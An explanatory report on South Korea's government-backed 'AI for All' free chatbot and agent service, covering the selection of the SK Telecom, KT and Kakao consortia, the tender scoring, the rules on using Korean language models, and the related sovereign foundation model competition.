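# The Three Consortia Running South Korea's AI for All Service

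## What AI for All is and who runs it

AI for All (모두의 AI in Korean, and "AI for Everyone" in some English reports) is a South Korean government project to give everyone in the country a free AI chatbot with no usage limits and, later, AI agents that carry out errands for them. On 28 August 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose three consortia, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to build and run it. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that there were six applicants. The services must mainly use Korean AI models, and the ministry has set the public launch for 15 December 2026.

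A consortium here is a group of companies and institutions that bid together and share the work under one lead company. Each of the three is building its own service, so AI for All is a common name for three products. The ministry finalized 모두의 AI as the shared brand only on 2 December (이, 2026, *과기부, 대국민 AI 브랜드 확정…15일 동시 출시*).

It is less clear how far the three are supposed to compete. In July the government wanted two or three rival platforms so that no single company could monopolise the service, according to *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026). *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026) quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, telling the operators on 4 September that the project would foster collaboration under one brand "rather than inducing competition among consortia". But at the same briefing one of Bae's officials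 said that the busier services would probably get more of the government's computing power, which would be a form of competition.

### Two telecom companies and a messaging company

South Korea's three major mobile carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, all take part in the project, as The Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Carriers Join Forces for "AI for Everyone" Project* reported in August. SK Telecom and KT each lead a consortium. Kakao leads the third, which includes LG Uplus and several other LG group companies.

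SK Telecom is the SK conglomerate's mobile carrier and, according to TechSpot, one of the country's two largest telecom companies, along with KT. It also develops its own large language models. It wants people to be able to access AI for All by ordinary phone call and text message, which would suit older users who struggle with apps.

KT, formerly Korea Telecom, was once the state telephone company and is now a private business that sells mobile service, broadband and internet television. Its consortium plans to put the AI inside websites and apps that people already use, including the web portal Daum, the price-comparison site Danawa, the fashion shop Musinsa and the property service Zigbang.

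Kakao runs KakaoTalk, a messaging app with 49.1 million monthly users, more than 90% of the population, according to Finejin's *Kakao deploys ChatGPT to defend ubiquitous rank among Koreans*. Kakao plans for people to reach its AI for All service through the app. One purpose of AI for All is to make Koreans less dependent on ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, but Kakao had already brought ChatGPT into KakaoTalk.

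The science ministry is in charge of the project. It wrote the rules, picked the operators, supplies the first computing hardware, and negotiates with other ministries over access to public data. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which works under the ministry, runs the tender and supervises the operators. The companies are responsible for building the services and finding people to use them.

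### From chatbot to agent

All three services depend on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. A model can produce an answer, a summary or a letter by repeating that prediction. A chatbot is the interface through which a user types or speaks to the model and receives its reply.

An agent uses the same kind of model to complete tasks. The model breaks a request into steps, calls other software to carry out a step, and uses the result to choose the next one. This usually requires an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program can request data or an action from another.

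A chatbot can explain where to get a copy of a resident registration, a document that Korean offices often ask for, but an agent would check the user's identity, request the certificate from the government's system through an API and hand it over. Where no API exists, as in many shops and some public offices, the agent can't complete the request this way. Financial News' *"AI for All" to Be Built by SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT* (2026) reports that SK Telecom's solution is to look up the phone number and arrange a call.

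AI for All runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Developers need them to train a model, and operators need them each time the model answers a user, so a free service without limits costs more to run as people use it more. The government is supplying the operators with Nvidia B200 GPUs.

The operators have to offer three layers of service. One is a general chatbot for everyday questions, searches and writing, and the promise of free and unlimited use applies most clearly to it. PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* calls South Korea the first G20 country to make that commitment.

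The public AI agent deals with the state on the user's behalf. *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026), an Asia Today report in Mahoning Matters, describes an agent that works out which benefits and programmes fit a person, tells them in advance and helps them apply. The advance notice is the unusual part, since people won't think to ask a chatbot about a benefit they have never heard of. Kim and Han also list certificates, public facility bookings and scholarship recommendations.

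Specialised agents each cover one field, such as health, finance, shopping, property or tax. Partner companies and startups will build many of them, and an operator may charge for them. "Free AI for everyone" accurately describes the general chatbot and the public agent, but not everything the operators will eventually sell.

Of the three, the public agent probably matters most to the project's chances. On 1 December, Bae told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90% as good as the paid services of some foreign companies, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). A day later, Bae described the quality as on a par with global services, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Neither report mentions a test to support the claim. Even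 if the 90% figure is accurate, a slightly weaker chatbot gives people little reason to leave the one they already have, whereas ChatGPT does not offer them a connection to government offices. Bae seems to agree. At the September briefing, the minister warned that AI for All "will be a failure" without a clear difference from foreign services.

### Why the government wants it

Before the tender, AI for All was a core election pledge of President Lee Jae-myung. In September 2025, his government included laying the foundations for AI for All among its national tasks, according to the lecture *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김, 2026).

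The government's argument for the service starts from equal access. When presenting the plan on 13 July, Minister Bae said everyone should learn AI the way they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, and use it without worrying about the cost, as 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수* reported. The government is worried about a gap in AI use. In a government survey that Mahoning Matters cites, 31.9% of digitally vulnerable people, a group that includes older and low-income residents, had used an AI service, compared with 59.4% of the general public.

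It is less clear that a free chatbot closes that gap. Kim and Han report that about 23 million people in the country use generative AI and only about 2 million of them pay. Around 21 million people therefore already use AI for free, so the price of a basic chatbot can't be the only thing keeping the rest away. Unfamiliarity with apps seems at least as good an explanation. If so, SK Telecom's phone line may do more for equal access than making the chatbot free.

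Price comes back in with the next argument, which is about dependence on foreign companies. Free versions of foreign chatbots come with strict limits, and their owners can raise prices or withdraw the service whenever they like. The government's own website gives this as a reason for the project, in an article by Koh (2026), *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*. The exposure is large. The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026), carrying a report by the news agency AFP, cites a market researcher's estimate that roughly half of the 51 million population used generative AI apps in February, nearly 23 million of them ChatGPT. (That is about the figure Kim and Han give for users of all such services together, so the two counts can't both be exact. Either way one American company has most of the market.)

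The government also has an openly stated industrial motive. Bae told the operators in September that the core objective was to raise the country's own capabilities in AI models, AI chips and agents. The government hopes that having more users will improve Korean models.

President Lee told a cabinet meeting on 1 December that South Korea was developing public AI to protect national security and stop national data from leaking, Reuters reported. Lee cited a breach involving Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and said, "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us." According to 최 (2026), *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, in the Korean daily Electronic Times, Lee also acknowledged that security alone would not attract users, who would want good performance and some benefit for themselves, and insisted that the project must not fail under any circumstances.

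At the same meeting, Lee told the cabinet that a free service was not very desirable, because people place little value on what they get for nothing. He preferred that users pay something and get it back, perhaps through coupons that the operators would have to compete for, or through a "data dividend" for people who share records of how they use the service. Bae had just presented free access as a key benefit, and repeated the next day that the services would be free. 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reports that the government will launch a free service while it studies vouchers and the dividend. If so, users will pay nothing on 15 December, and what they pay later is undecided.

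Doubts outside the government are mostly about what happens after the launch. The Korea Times' *Can AI be a public utility?* (2026) reports a debate among experts and on social media over whether unlimited access can last. In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, an analysis for the Korea Economic Institute, Haggard (2026) worries that the country has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services. This second problem seems more serious, because a government can ration a service that costs too much but may not notice when one steers people towards the wrong benefit.

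### From the July announcement to the December launch

The launch date has held so far, but the beta, or trial version, has been delayed. In July the ministry planned to open it in late September, and The Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* still gave the end of September on 18 August, when the ministry announced the six bids. By the 4 September briefing, the plan had changed to a closed beta in October, open only to a limited group of users. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the Korea Internet & Security Agency and the state's AI safety institute were to help verify security first. Those checks may well explain the delay, though Han and Shin do not report the ministry giving them as the reason.

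The closed beta began on 16 October to test how complete the services were and how well they performed tasks in real use, according to 유 (2026) in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*. The government planned to hold its first inspection in private that same day, according to a report two days earlier by 김 (2026), *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
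| 13 July 2026 | Bae presents the plan at a fiscal strategy meeting under President Lee; the ministry opens the call for proposals | 정; Mahoning Matters |
| 20 July | Bae explains the public AI agent at a press conference | Kim and Han |
| 28 August | The ministry selects the SK Telecom, KT and Kakao consortia | Nam |
| 4 September | Kickoff briefing with the three operators; the closed beta is now due in October | Han and Shin |
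| September | Month in which the ministry planned to sign agreements with the operators | Nam |
| 16 October | The closed beta begins; planned date of the first government inspection | 유; 김 |
| 1 December | Bae gives the cabinet 15 December as the launch date | AsiaOne |
| 2 December | The ministry confirms the date and the common brand | The Korea Herald; 이 |
| 15 December | Planned public launch of all three services | 이 |
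| From 2027 | Planned extension of AI agents to the whole population | 정 |

In July the ministry promised a launch "within this year", and by mid-August it was aiming for December. The 2 December announcement kept that target. All three services are due on the same day, and when the announcement was made, each company was still putting its service through a final review.

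## How the government chose the operators

The science ministry opened the call for proposals on 13 July and named the winners on 28 August, less than seven weeks later. Reviewers first judged the bids on paper, mainly for technical soundness. The companies that passed then presented their planned services to a panel. Half of the points at that stage were for ease of use and the plan for winning and keeping users, which largely explains why companies that already had huge numbers of customers won.

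### What bidders had to promise

The ministry and NIPA explained the terms at a public briefing in Seoul on 21 July. 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]* contains the main questions and answers. Winners would have to start a beta in September, launch both the general chatbot and the public AI agent in December, and make the essential functions of both free and unlimited. Bidders also had to propose specialised agents that drew on their own strengths. These agents could carry advertising and charge fees.

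Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, said that operators had to launch a distinct AI for All service, not just add a few AI features to an existing app. He said they could connect it to their existing services and offer it as an app, a website or in some other form. A company that was ready could open the beta to the whole country in September, and one that wasn't could start small and expand.

A bidder did not need its own language model, so in principle a fairly small software company could apply. The tender required Korean models for most of the work, but a company could rent another firm's model through an API, download an openly published one or negotiate for access. 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*, reported from the same briefing that bids with a higher share of Korean models would score higher.

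Some of the rules were still unfinished three weeks before the deadline, when companies were already looking for partners. Lee Myeon-seong, who leads NIPA's AI for All team, thought one company might be able to join two consortia if it did different work in each, but NIPA had not decided what would happen if both won.

Lee Jong-geun also explained that the ministry spoke of "two or three" winners because the number would depend on how many companies the reviewers found could do the job well. This allowed the government to have rival platforms without supporting a weak third bid for the sake of variety. If the ministry chose three operators, it planned to give the second-placed company half as many GPUs as that company would receive if there were only two.

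### Six bids instead of ten

The government extended the original bid deadline of 11 August by a week but kept the year-end launch, according to coverage listed alongside 이 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 공모 마감…네이버·코난 불참 속 통신 3사·AI 기업 총출동*. The ministry still intended to choose the winners by the end of August, so the extension left it one week less to decide.

Lee Jong-geun had expected about ten applicants, perhaps more, but six applied. The terms may partly explain the shortfall. The day before the briefing, 유 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 사업 본궤도···AI 업계 컨소시엄 윤곽 나오나* that the tight schedule and the need to combine models, platforms and specialised services were pushing companies into alliances. KT, for example, bid together with Upstage, Motif Technologies, NC AI and Saltlux, which also develop AI. If the ministry had asked only for a chatbot, some of these four might have led their own bids.

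남 (2026), in *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은*, set out what each applicant offered.

| Lead applicant | Partners | Main offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 19 | Its own model and infrastructure, and experience of running its AI assistant, A. (에이닷) | Selected |
| Kakao | 14 | Partners with a record in each field, together with its own contact with the public | Selected |
| KT | 16 | An alliance of Korean AI companies with education, shopping and media services | Selected |
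| ESTsoft | 7 | Experience of running popular PC software, with cloud and security partners | Rejected after presenting |
| Genon | None | XENA, a public portal for AI services that was already running | Rejected after presenting |
| MKD | None | Keural, a platform for automating office work | Eliminated in the written review |

ESTsoft makes the ALTools utilities and the ALYac antivirus program, and sells AI search and chatbots. Its partners included the cloud company Megazone, the office-software company Polaris Office and the Korea Productivity Center. On 9 August, ESTsoft was the only lead company whose line-up of partners had taken shape, according to *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열* (박, 2026).

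Genon argued that it could quickly turn its XENA portal into the government service. It had started planning XENA the year before with the aims of AI for All in mind, and had run it since May. This was an advantage because the service had to launch in December. But XENA was only about three months old, and Genon had no partner to bring it an audience.

The startup MKD had built Keural, a platform for businesses. It answers questions from an organisation's internal data, organises documents and carries out office tasks, either on the customer's own servers or as an online service. MKD's chief executive, Kim Min-geun, thought this was close enough to what AI for All needed.

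### Why Naver stayed out

Naver's absence was conspicuous because it is Korea's largest mobile platform operator and has its own language model, HyperCLOVA X. *이통3사·네카오, 정부 '모두의 AI' 참여 채비* (서, 2026) reported that in mid-July its cloud subsidiary, Naver Cloud, was waiting to see the detailed terms. On 9 August, 박 still listed Naver Cloud among the companies recruiting partners, but nine days later it did not apply.

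A Naver Cloud official said that, after an internal review, the company had decided to concentrate on projects already under way, including a cloud system for the shipbuilder HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering and a military AI project with Korea University. Konan Technology, which had also looked like a possible bidder, gave a similar reason, saying it wanted to put its resources into AI for businesses and particular industries.

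Nam reports other motives that Naver did not state. The company was reportedly worried about the tight timetable and having to use other firms' models, and it expected a limited return on its investment. It also already offers free AI services on its own platforms. In January, the government had eliminated Naver from the sovereign foundation model project, a separate competition to develop Korean language models from scratch, over doubts about the independence of HyperCLOVA X's data. Nam suggests that a second defeat could have deepened the market's doubts about Naver's AI.

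Fear of a second defeat can't explain much by itself. KT and Kakao had also failed to win places in the foundation model competition, and 박 reported that both were staking a great deal on AI for All. Motif, which the government eliminated at a later stage of that competition, joined KT's bid. For these companies, the earlier failure seems to have been a reason to try again. The poor expected return is a more convincing explanation, since Naver would have had to build a second free service alongside those it already ran, but Kakao also had its own AI products and chose to bid.

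### How LG Uplus joined Kakao

LG Uplus's route into the project was harder to follow. From July, reporters wrote that it was preparing to take part with LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, and by 9 August 박 counted it among the lead companies looking for partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 18 August, just after the deadline, 서 (2026) still reported in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참* that all three mobile carriers were forming separate consortia, with LG Uplus's built around LG AI Research.

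The ministry's list came out that evening, and LG Uplus was not on it as a lead company. *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)* (서, 2026), published at 7:59 p.m., listed the carrier as a member of Kakao's consortium, together with LG AI Research, LG Electronics and the IT services company LG CNS. The companies had either agreed on a joint bid late or kept it quiet until the deadline.

In its statement that day, Kakao spoke generally of working with partners who had proven abilities in each field. It did not explain why LG Uplus had dropped its own bid, if LG Uplus had ever firmly planned one. The scoring rules suggest a plausible reason. LG had strong models, and Kakao had an app that almost everyone in the country uses. The tender also required every operator to use models from another company, a condition Kakao could meet with LG's. If they had bid separately, each would have competed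 for one of at most three places without the other's advantage.

### The written review and the presentations

Two sets of criteria applied, and 서, 안 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] '모두의 AI' 5개사 서류평가 통과…SKT·KT·카카오·이스트소프트·제논*, reported the points for both.

| Round | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Written review | Competitiveness of the AI models and the service | 40 |
| Written review | Use of GPUs and plan for running the infrastructure | 30 |
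| Written review | Plan for developing the service | 30 |
| Presentation | Ease of use, and strategy for winning and keeping users | 50 |
| Presentation | Quality and stability of the service | 30 |
| Presentation | Contribution to the Korean AI ecosystem | 20 |
| Presentation | Bonus for the scale of "company matching" | Up to 3 |

"Ecosystem" here means the wider Korean AI industry. At the July briefing, Kim Myeong-seon of NIPA said that a consortium could earn credit in this category by including a Korean AI chipmaker, because many of these firms are startups. "Company matching" probably refers to what a bidder contributes alongside the state's support, which is what "matching" usually means in Korean public funding.

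Bids closed on the evening of 18 August, and the ministry told the applicants the result of the written review on 21 August, which left about three days to read six proposals. Five passed and MKD's did not. A ministry official told 서 and colleagues that the reviewers had judged whether each bid was suitable, mainly on technical grounds, but did not say where MKD's fell short. MKD's product was made for organisations, while the other five lead companies all had some experience of serving the general public, so MKD may have fallen short on scale as much as on technology.

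The official's description suggests that the written review was pass/fail. If its scores did not carry over, model quality helped a bidder reach the second round and then counted mainly toward the 30 points for quality and stability, so a company with an excellent model but no audience would have had a poor chance.

The five remaining applicants presented on 27 August at NIPA's offices in Songpa, in south-eastern Seoul. Kakao and ESTsoft presented first, followed by KT, SK Telecom and Genon. According to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 발표평가 종료⋯이르면 28일 최종 사업자 공개 [현장]*, each had 25 minutes to present and another 25 to answer the reviewers' questions. Partners also attended, including Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, who sat in on KT's session. The presentations included a video of a prototype, which is a much easier test than letting reviewers use the service themselves.

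The last session ended at about five in the afternoon, and the ministry announced SK Telecom, Kakao and KT as the winners before ten the next morning.

The ministry did not publish the scores or the ranking. It said the applicants had asked it not to, 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]* reported. The ministry listed the winners in Korean alphabetical order, so the order of the names did not reveal the ranking. The ranking mattered because first place brought twice as many GPUs as second or third.

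Companies, especially those listed on the stock market, understandably want to hide a low score. The ministry described what the reviewers had assessed, but 안 and Nam report no ministry explanation of why these three beat ESTsoft and Genon. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the two smaller companies lost narrowly, or whether they matched the winners on quality and fell behind only on access to users.

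### Whether the terms favoured large platforms

Criticism of the tender began before 28 August, when the ministry chose three of the biggest firms in the field. On 26 August, Lee Hyun-kyu, a professor of computer engineering at Incheon National University, argued in *'모두의 AI' 사업의 성공 조건* (2026) that the project should make room for smaller companies and a variety of services instead of lining up big firms.

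The points support at least part of this criticism. On the day of the result, 김 (2026) concluded in *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는* that the selection had put more weight on the ability to spread the service than on model performance. Half the presentation score depended on reaching and keeping users, which gave an advantage to companies that already had a phone network or a messaging app. ESTsoft could point to its popular software, but a new entrant could offer only a plan for attracting users.

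Still, reach is a reasonable criterion for a service meant for everyone. A better chatbot that few people open would do little for equal access, and someone who has never used AI is more likely to try it inside a familiar app. The timetable is harder to defend, because the winners had less than four months between selection and launch, which made existing customers far more valuable. With a year to build an audience, a smaller operator might have made up some of the difference.

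Lee Jong-geun had conceded at the July briefing that the schedule was tight, but he said operators would build services on existing models and would not have to develop new ones, which takes longer. Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru, told 김 that those models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones and that what mattered most was whether the operators could raise the quality by December. If Kim is right, the short schedule was a problem for the winners as well as for the companies it shut out.

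The ministry could cite its open terms as evidence that it treated smaller companies fairly. Firms without their own model could bid, and models that had lost in the foundation model competition could still qualify. The ecosystem points rewarded large companies for bringing in small ones. Many startups are now members of the winning consortia, but the terms helped them much more as partners than as leaders, and a partner depends on the lead company for its place in the service.

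Lee also replied that winning once should not guarantee support forever. He said that if an operator attracted conspicuously few users, the government would need to consider choosing a new company after an annual review. This was an idea for discussion, not yet a rule, and it set no minimum number of users. Lee expected user numbers to show which services were good and thought them a better guide than technical benchmarks, but this measure suits the present operators best. A company with a national messaging app can attract many users with a mediocre assistant, while a rejected bidder would have to keep a competing service running without the government's GPUs until a place opened. An annual review could therefore put real pressure on the weakest of the three operators, but ESTsoft or Genon would find it difficult to take that operator's place.

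## The Korean models and the rules for using them

The tender requires at least 50% of the AI work to come from Korean models that meet a government standard of independent development, and at least 30% to come from Korean models that another company built. Operators may use foreign models only for functions that are hard to provide with Korean ones. 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]* gives the examples of difficult reasoning and multimodal functions, which handle pictures or sound as well as text.

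The 50% quota guarantees Korean developers a market, and the 30% quota stops each operator from keeping that market to itself. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao all have their own language models, and each would probably find it simplest to use only those. If they did, AI for All would do little for companies like Upstage or Motif Technologies, which develop models but have no national audience.

### Whether the quotas add up to 80%

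Journalists have described the total required share of Korean models in different ways. 박, citing the tender guide, put the minimum at 80%. 서 listed the 50% and 30% quotas together with a 20% limit on foreign models. 안, reporting on the July briefing, gave the two quotas but did not mention a limit or a total.

The 50% and 30% quotas can overlap, so they don't add up to a requirement of 80%. If an operator did 20% of the work with its own model and 30% with Upstage's, and both models met the independence standard, it would satisfy both quotas with Korean models doing only half of the work. At the briefing, Lee Jong-geun of the science ministry confirmed that one model can count toward both quotas. Lee said that a company with no model of its own could take its 50% from another company's model, and would then automatically meet the 30% condition.

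So the 80% must come from the limit on foreign models, which means 박's figure and 서's limit are two ways of stating the same rule. 박 attributes the figure to the tender guide itself, so 80% is very likely the real minimum. The distinction hardly matters for the three winners. If an operator's own model does at least half of the work, the 30% from other companies must be added to that half, because a single answer can't come from both, and the total is then at least 80%.

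The rule may still have a gap. As 서 words it, the independence standard applies to the 50%, while the 30% only has to come from another company's "domestic" model. If the ministry reads the rule that way, part of the Korean share could come from foreign models that a Korean company has adapted. An operator would comply under every reading if it gave 80% of its work to models that meet the standard, including at least 30% to other companies' models.

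### What the percentages measure

A percentage of "use" could be measured in several ways. In July, Lee said the government was considering counting output tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model writes.

The choice can determine whether an operator passes. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 requests and sends the 200 hardest to a foreign model, which writes much longer answers.

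| Model | Requests | Tokens per answer | Output tokens | Share of requests | Share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own | 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 50% | 22% |
| Another Korean company's | 300 | 200 | 60,000 | 30% | 13% |
| Foreign | 200 | 1,500 | 300,000 | 20% | 65% |

The operator meets every condition exactly if use is measured by requests, but fails all of them if it is measured by output tokens, nearly two thirds of which come from the foreign model. With answers of these lengths, the operator could send only 32 of the 1,000 requests to the foreign model without exceeding a 20% limit on output tokens. Counting features would be the loosest method, because a service with ten functions could use a foreign model for two of them, however heavily people used those two.

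Output tokens are a sensible choice because they follow the computing work more closely than a count of requests does. But they are easy to manipulate, since an operator could raise its Korean share by having its Korean models write longer answers than users want. Models also divide text differently, so the same Korean sentence may be 20 tokens in one model and 30 in another. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and if the ministry counts that reasoning, a single hard problem can outweigh dozens of everyday questions. The ministry would also need a way to weigh a picture or a spoken reply against a paragraph of text.

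### What makes a model Korean

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A developer who works "from scratch" designs the model and trains it, starting with untrained weights, on an enormous body of text. This first and most expensive stage of training is called pre-training. A much cheaper option is to download a finished model and train it a little further on Korean material, a step called fine-tuning. The result may produce excellent Korean, but most of its abilities come from the original developer's work.

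The independence standard comes from the sovereign foundation model project. According to Digital Today, the ministry did not accept models that only fine-tuned a foreign one in the competition's first round, and it required independent work from design to pre-training. It also rejected the use of another developer's encoder with its weights "frozen", meaning unchanged. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input, such as a picture or a recording, into numbers that the rest of the model can process. The encoder rule counted against Naver, which had used video and audio encoder weights from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

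The ministry allows open-source material, which it said developers commonly use, but it does not consider a model domestic if it contains someone else's finished weights unchanged. Companies in the second round told Digital Today that they couldn't tell where the line was. Each team was combining technology from several partners, and nobody knew whether one partner's contribution might disqualify the whole model. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister for science, had promised to minimise such uncertainty from the start of the round, but the teams began work before the detailed criteria existed.

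The standard is stricter than security alone would require. Once a Korean company has downloaded foreign weights and runs them on its own computers, the foreign developer can't raise the price or switch the model off, and users' questions don't have to leave the country, though the weights could still contain hidden flaws. But the company lacks the experience of having trained the model, and it may depend on the foreign developer again when it needs a better one. 이 (2026), in *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*, a column by a professor at Korea University, likewise describes the requirement as real capability of one's own in design, data and pre-training. The rule therefore fits the government's industrial aims better than its worries about prices and leaks.

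A model can lose the competition and still count towards the 50% quota. Lee explained in July that elimination did not mean a model had failed the independence standard. The competition ranks teams against one another and removes the weakest, while the quota depends only on whether each model qualifies. Going by Lee's answer, companies seem to judge first whether their own models qualify, and the government can then recognise them. The main models of two of the three operators, KT and Kakao, depend on this fairly weak check. Neither company won a place in the competition, so their models did not go through its later reviews.

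### The competition behind the models

In August 2025, the government chose five teams for the project, led by Naver, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC and LG, according to The Korea Times. Of these, only LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage reached the second round. Motif Technologies joined them as a fourth team and worked from February to July, while the others worked from January to June.

Ryu announced the second-round results on 18 August 2026, the same day the ministry announced the six bids for AI for All. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif did not. *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026) reported the average scores and the gap between the best and worst team in each part.

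| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Benchmarks are standard sets of problems used to compare models. Of the 40 points, 25 came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from around the world, and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a Korean public body. Ryu said that no team had scored above 30 on this part after conversion to the 40-point scale, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

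The four models' scores were close in August. Even if one team had come first in every part of the evaluation and another last, only 11.4 points out of 100 would have separated them, and Ryu said that each part had a different winner. The ministry did not name those winners or publish each team's scores, so readers cannot use the evaluation to rank the models that AI for All uses.

Motif's elimination is the most interesting result for AI for All. A ministry official said its performance on difficult benchmarks, including coding and agent tasks, was close to that of the world's leading technology companies. Ryu said it lost because reviewers rated it somewhat lower for usability and practical value. Ryu would not say which reviewers had marked it down, because the details could harm the company, and said no single part had decided the outcome. Still, the gap between teams was widest in the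 user scores, even though these carried the fewest points, so they may have done the most to separate the teams.

Members of the public took part in the user evaluation for the first time. About 1,400 people applied to join the panel, and the ministry drew 200 at random. Conflict-of-interest checks and missing submissions reduced the panel to 185. They controlled only 10 of the 25 user points, and the organisers filtered out ratings that looked like block voting, such as full marks for one company. Ryu said the public's scores did not change who advanced. The panel was small, but it tested whether ordinary people find a model's answers useful, which benchmarks do not measure.

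There was also an argument about "benchmaxing", which means tuning a model to a known test so that its score rises more than its real ability. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, where a model learns the test problems too closely to do well on new ones. The ministry therefore left the matter out of the scores. The finding makes the crudest kind of cheating less likely, but it is harder to rule out that a team spent most of its effort on the kinds of problem it knew would appear. Motif's high benchmark results and weaker usability roughly fit that explanation, but they also fit a small, research-minded company that hadn't spent much time polishing its product. Ryu described Motif as a company with a small research staff.

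The remaining teams will keep improving their models after AI for All opens. Each was to receive about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of 2026, nearly twice the 512 that the three AI for All operators share. The difference makes sense because training a model takes far more computing than building a service around a finished one. An official valued the GPU support at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in total, based on six months' rent. Further support reportedly includes 10 billion won for the joint purchase of copyrighted works and about 2 billion won a year for recruiting researchers from abroad.

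The plan was to choose two final teams in early 2027, but that may change. A day after the August results, 유 reported that the government was likely to reconsider the format because picking a winner among Korean companies would not be enough to compete globally. 이 doubts that another elimination round is the best use of limited chips and researchers. The change could help AI for All, because an elimination would take government support away from a developer whose model may be running in two national services at the time.

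Companies can keep developing a model after losing that support. 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] 독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*, describes Naver, NC AI and Motif using what they built for the competition in industries such as defence, shipbuilding and robotics.

### Which operator uses which model

Nam lists the models that each consortium planned to use when the ministry selected it.

| Operator | Model | Developer | Developer's position in the sovereign project |
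|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 (main model) | SK Telecom | Advanced in August 2026 |
| SK Telecom | Solar Open 2 | Upstage | Advanced in August 2026 |
| SK Telecom | Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | Eliminated in August 2026 |
| SK Telecom | K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | Advanced in August 2026 |
| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 (main model) | KT | Did not win a place |
| KT | Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | Advanced in August 2026 |
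| KT | Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | Eliminated in August 2026 |
| Kakao | Kanana | Kakao | Did not win a place |
| Kakao | EXAONE | LG AI Research | Advanced in August 2026 |
| Kakao | K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | Advanced in August 2026 |

SK Telecom has the strongest claim to using a proven model of its own. It built A.X K2 for the sovereign project, and The Asia Business Daily reports that the model passed the August evaluation. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, most of which are weights. More parameters generally allow a model to learn more, but they also make it expensive to run. If each parameter takes up one byte, A.X K2 needs 688 gigabytes of memory just to store them, several times what one B200 chip can hold. This gives SK Telecom a good reason not to use it for every simple question, such as one about the weather.

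The three services share several suppliers. Motif 3 and K-EXAONE 2.0 each appear in two of them, and Upstage supplies a different Solar model to each of the two telecom companies. All three of SK Telecom's outside models come from members of rival consortia. Upstage and Motif belong to KT's, and LG AI Research belongs to Kakao's. So the 30% quota has made competitors into customers. It also means that a person who tries all three services may sometimes get answers from the same model, and that the operators will have to distinguish their services mainly by what they connect the models to.

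The way the government set up the sovereign project makes this sharing easier. Asia Business Daily reported that the project's models would lean towards open source, and that the state's share of the funding would depend partly on how openly a team published its work. An operator that can download a rival's model doesn't need the rival to keep serving it. If the operator rents the model through an API instead, its service depends on the rival's computers staying up, and the rival can learn how much traffic the service gets.

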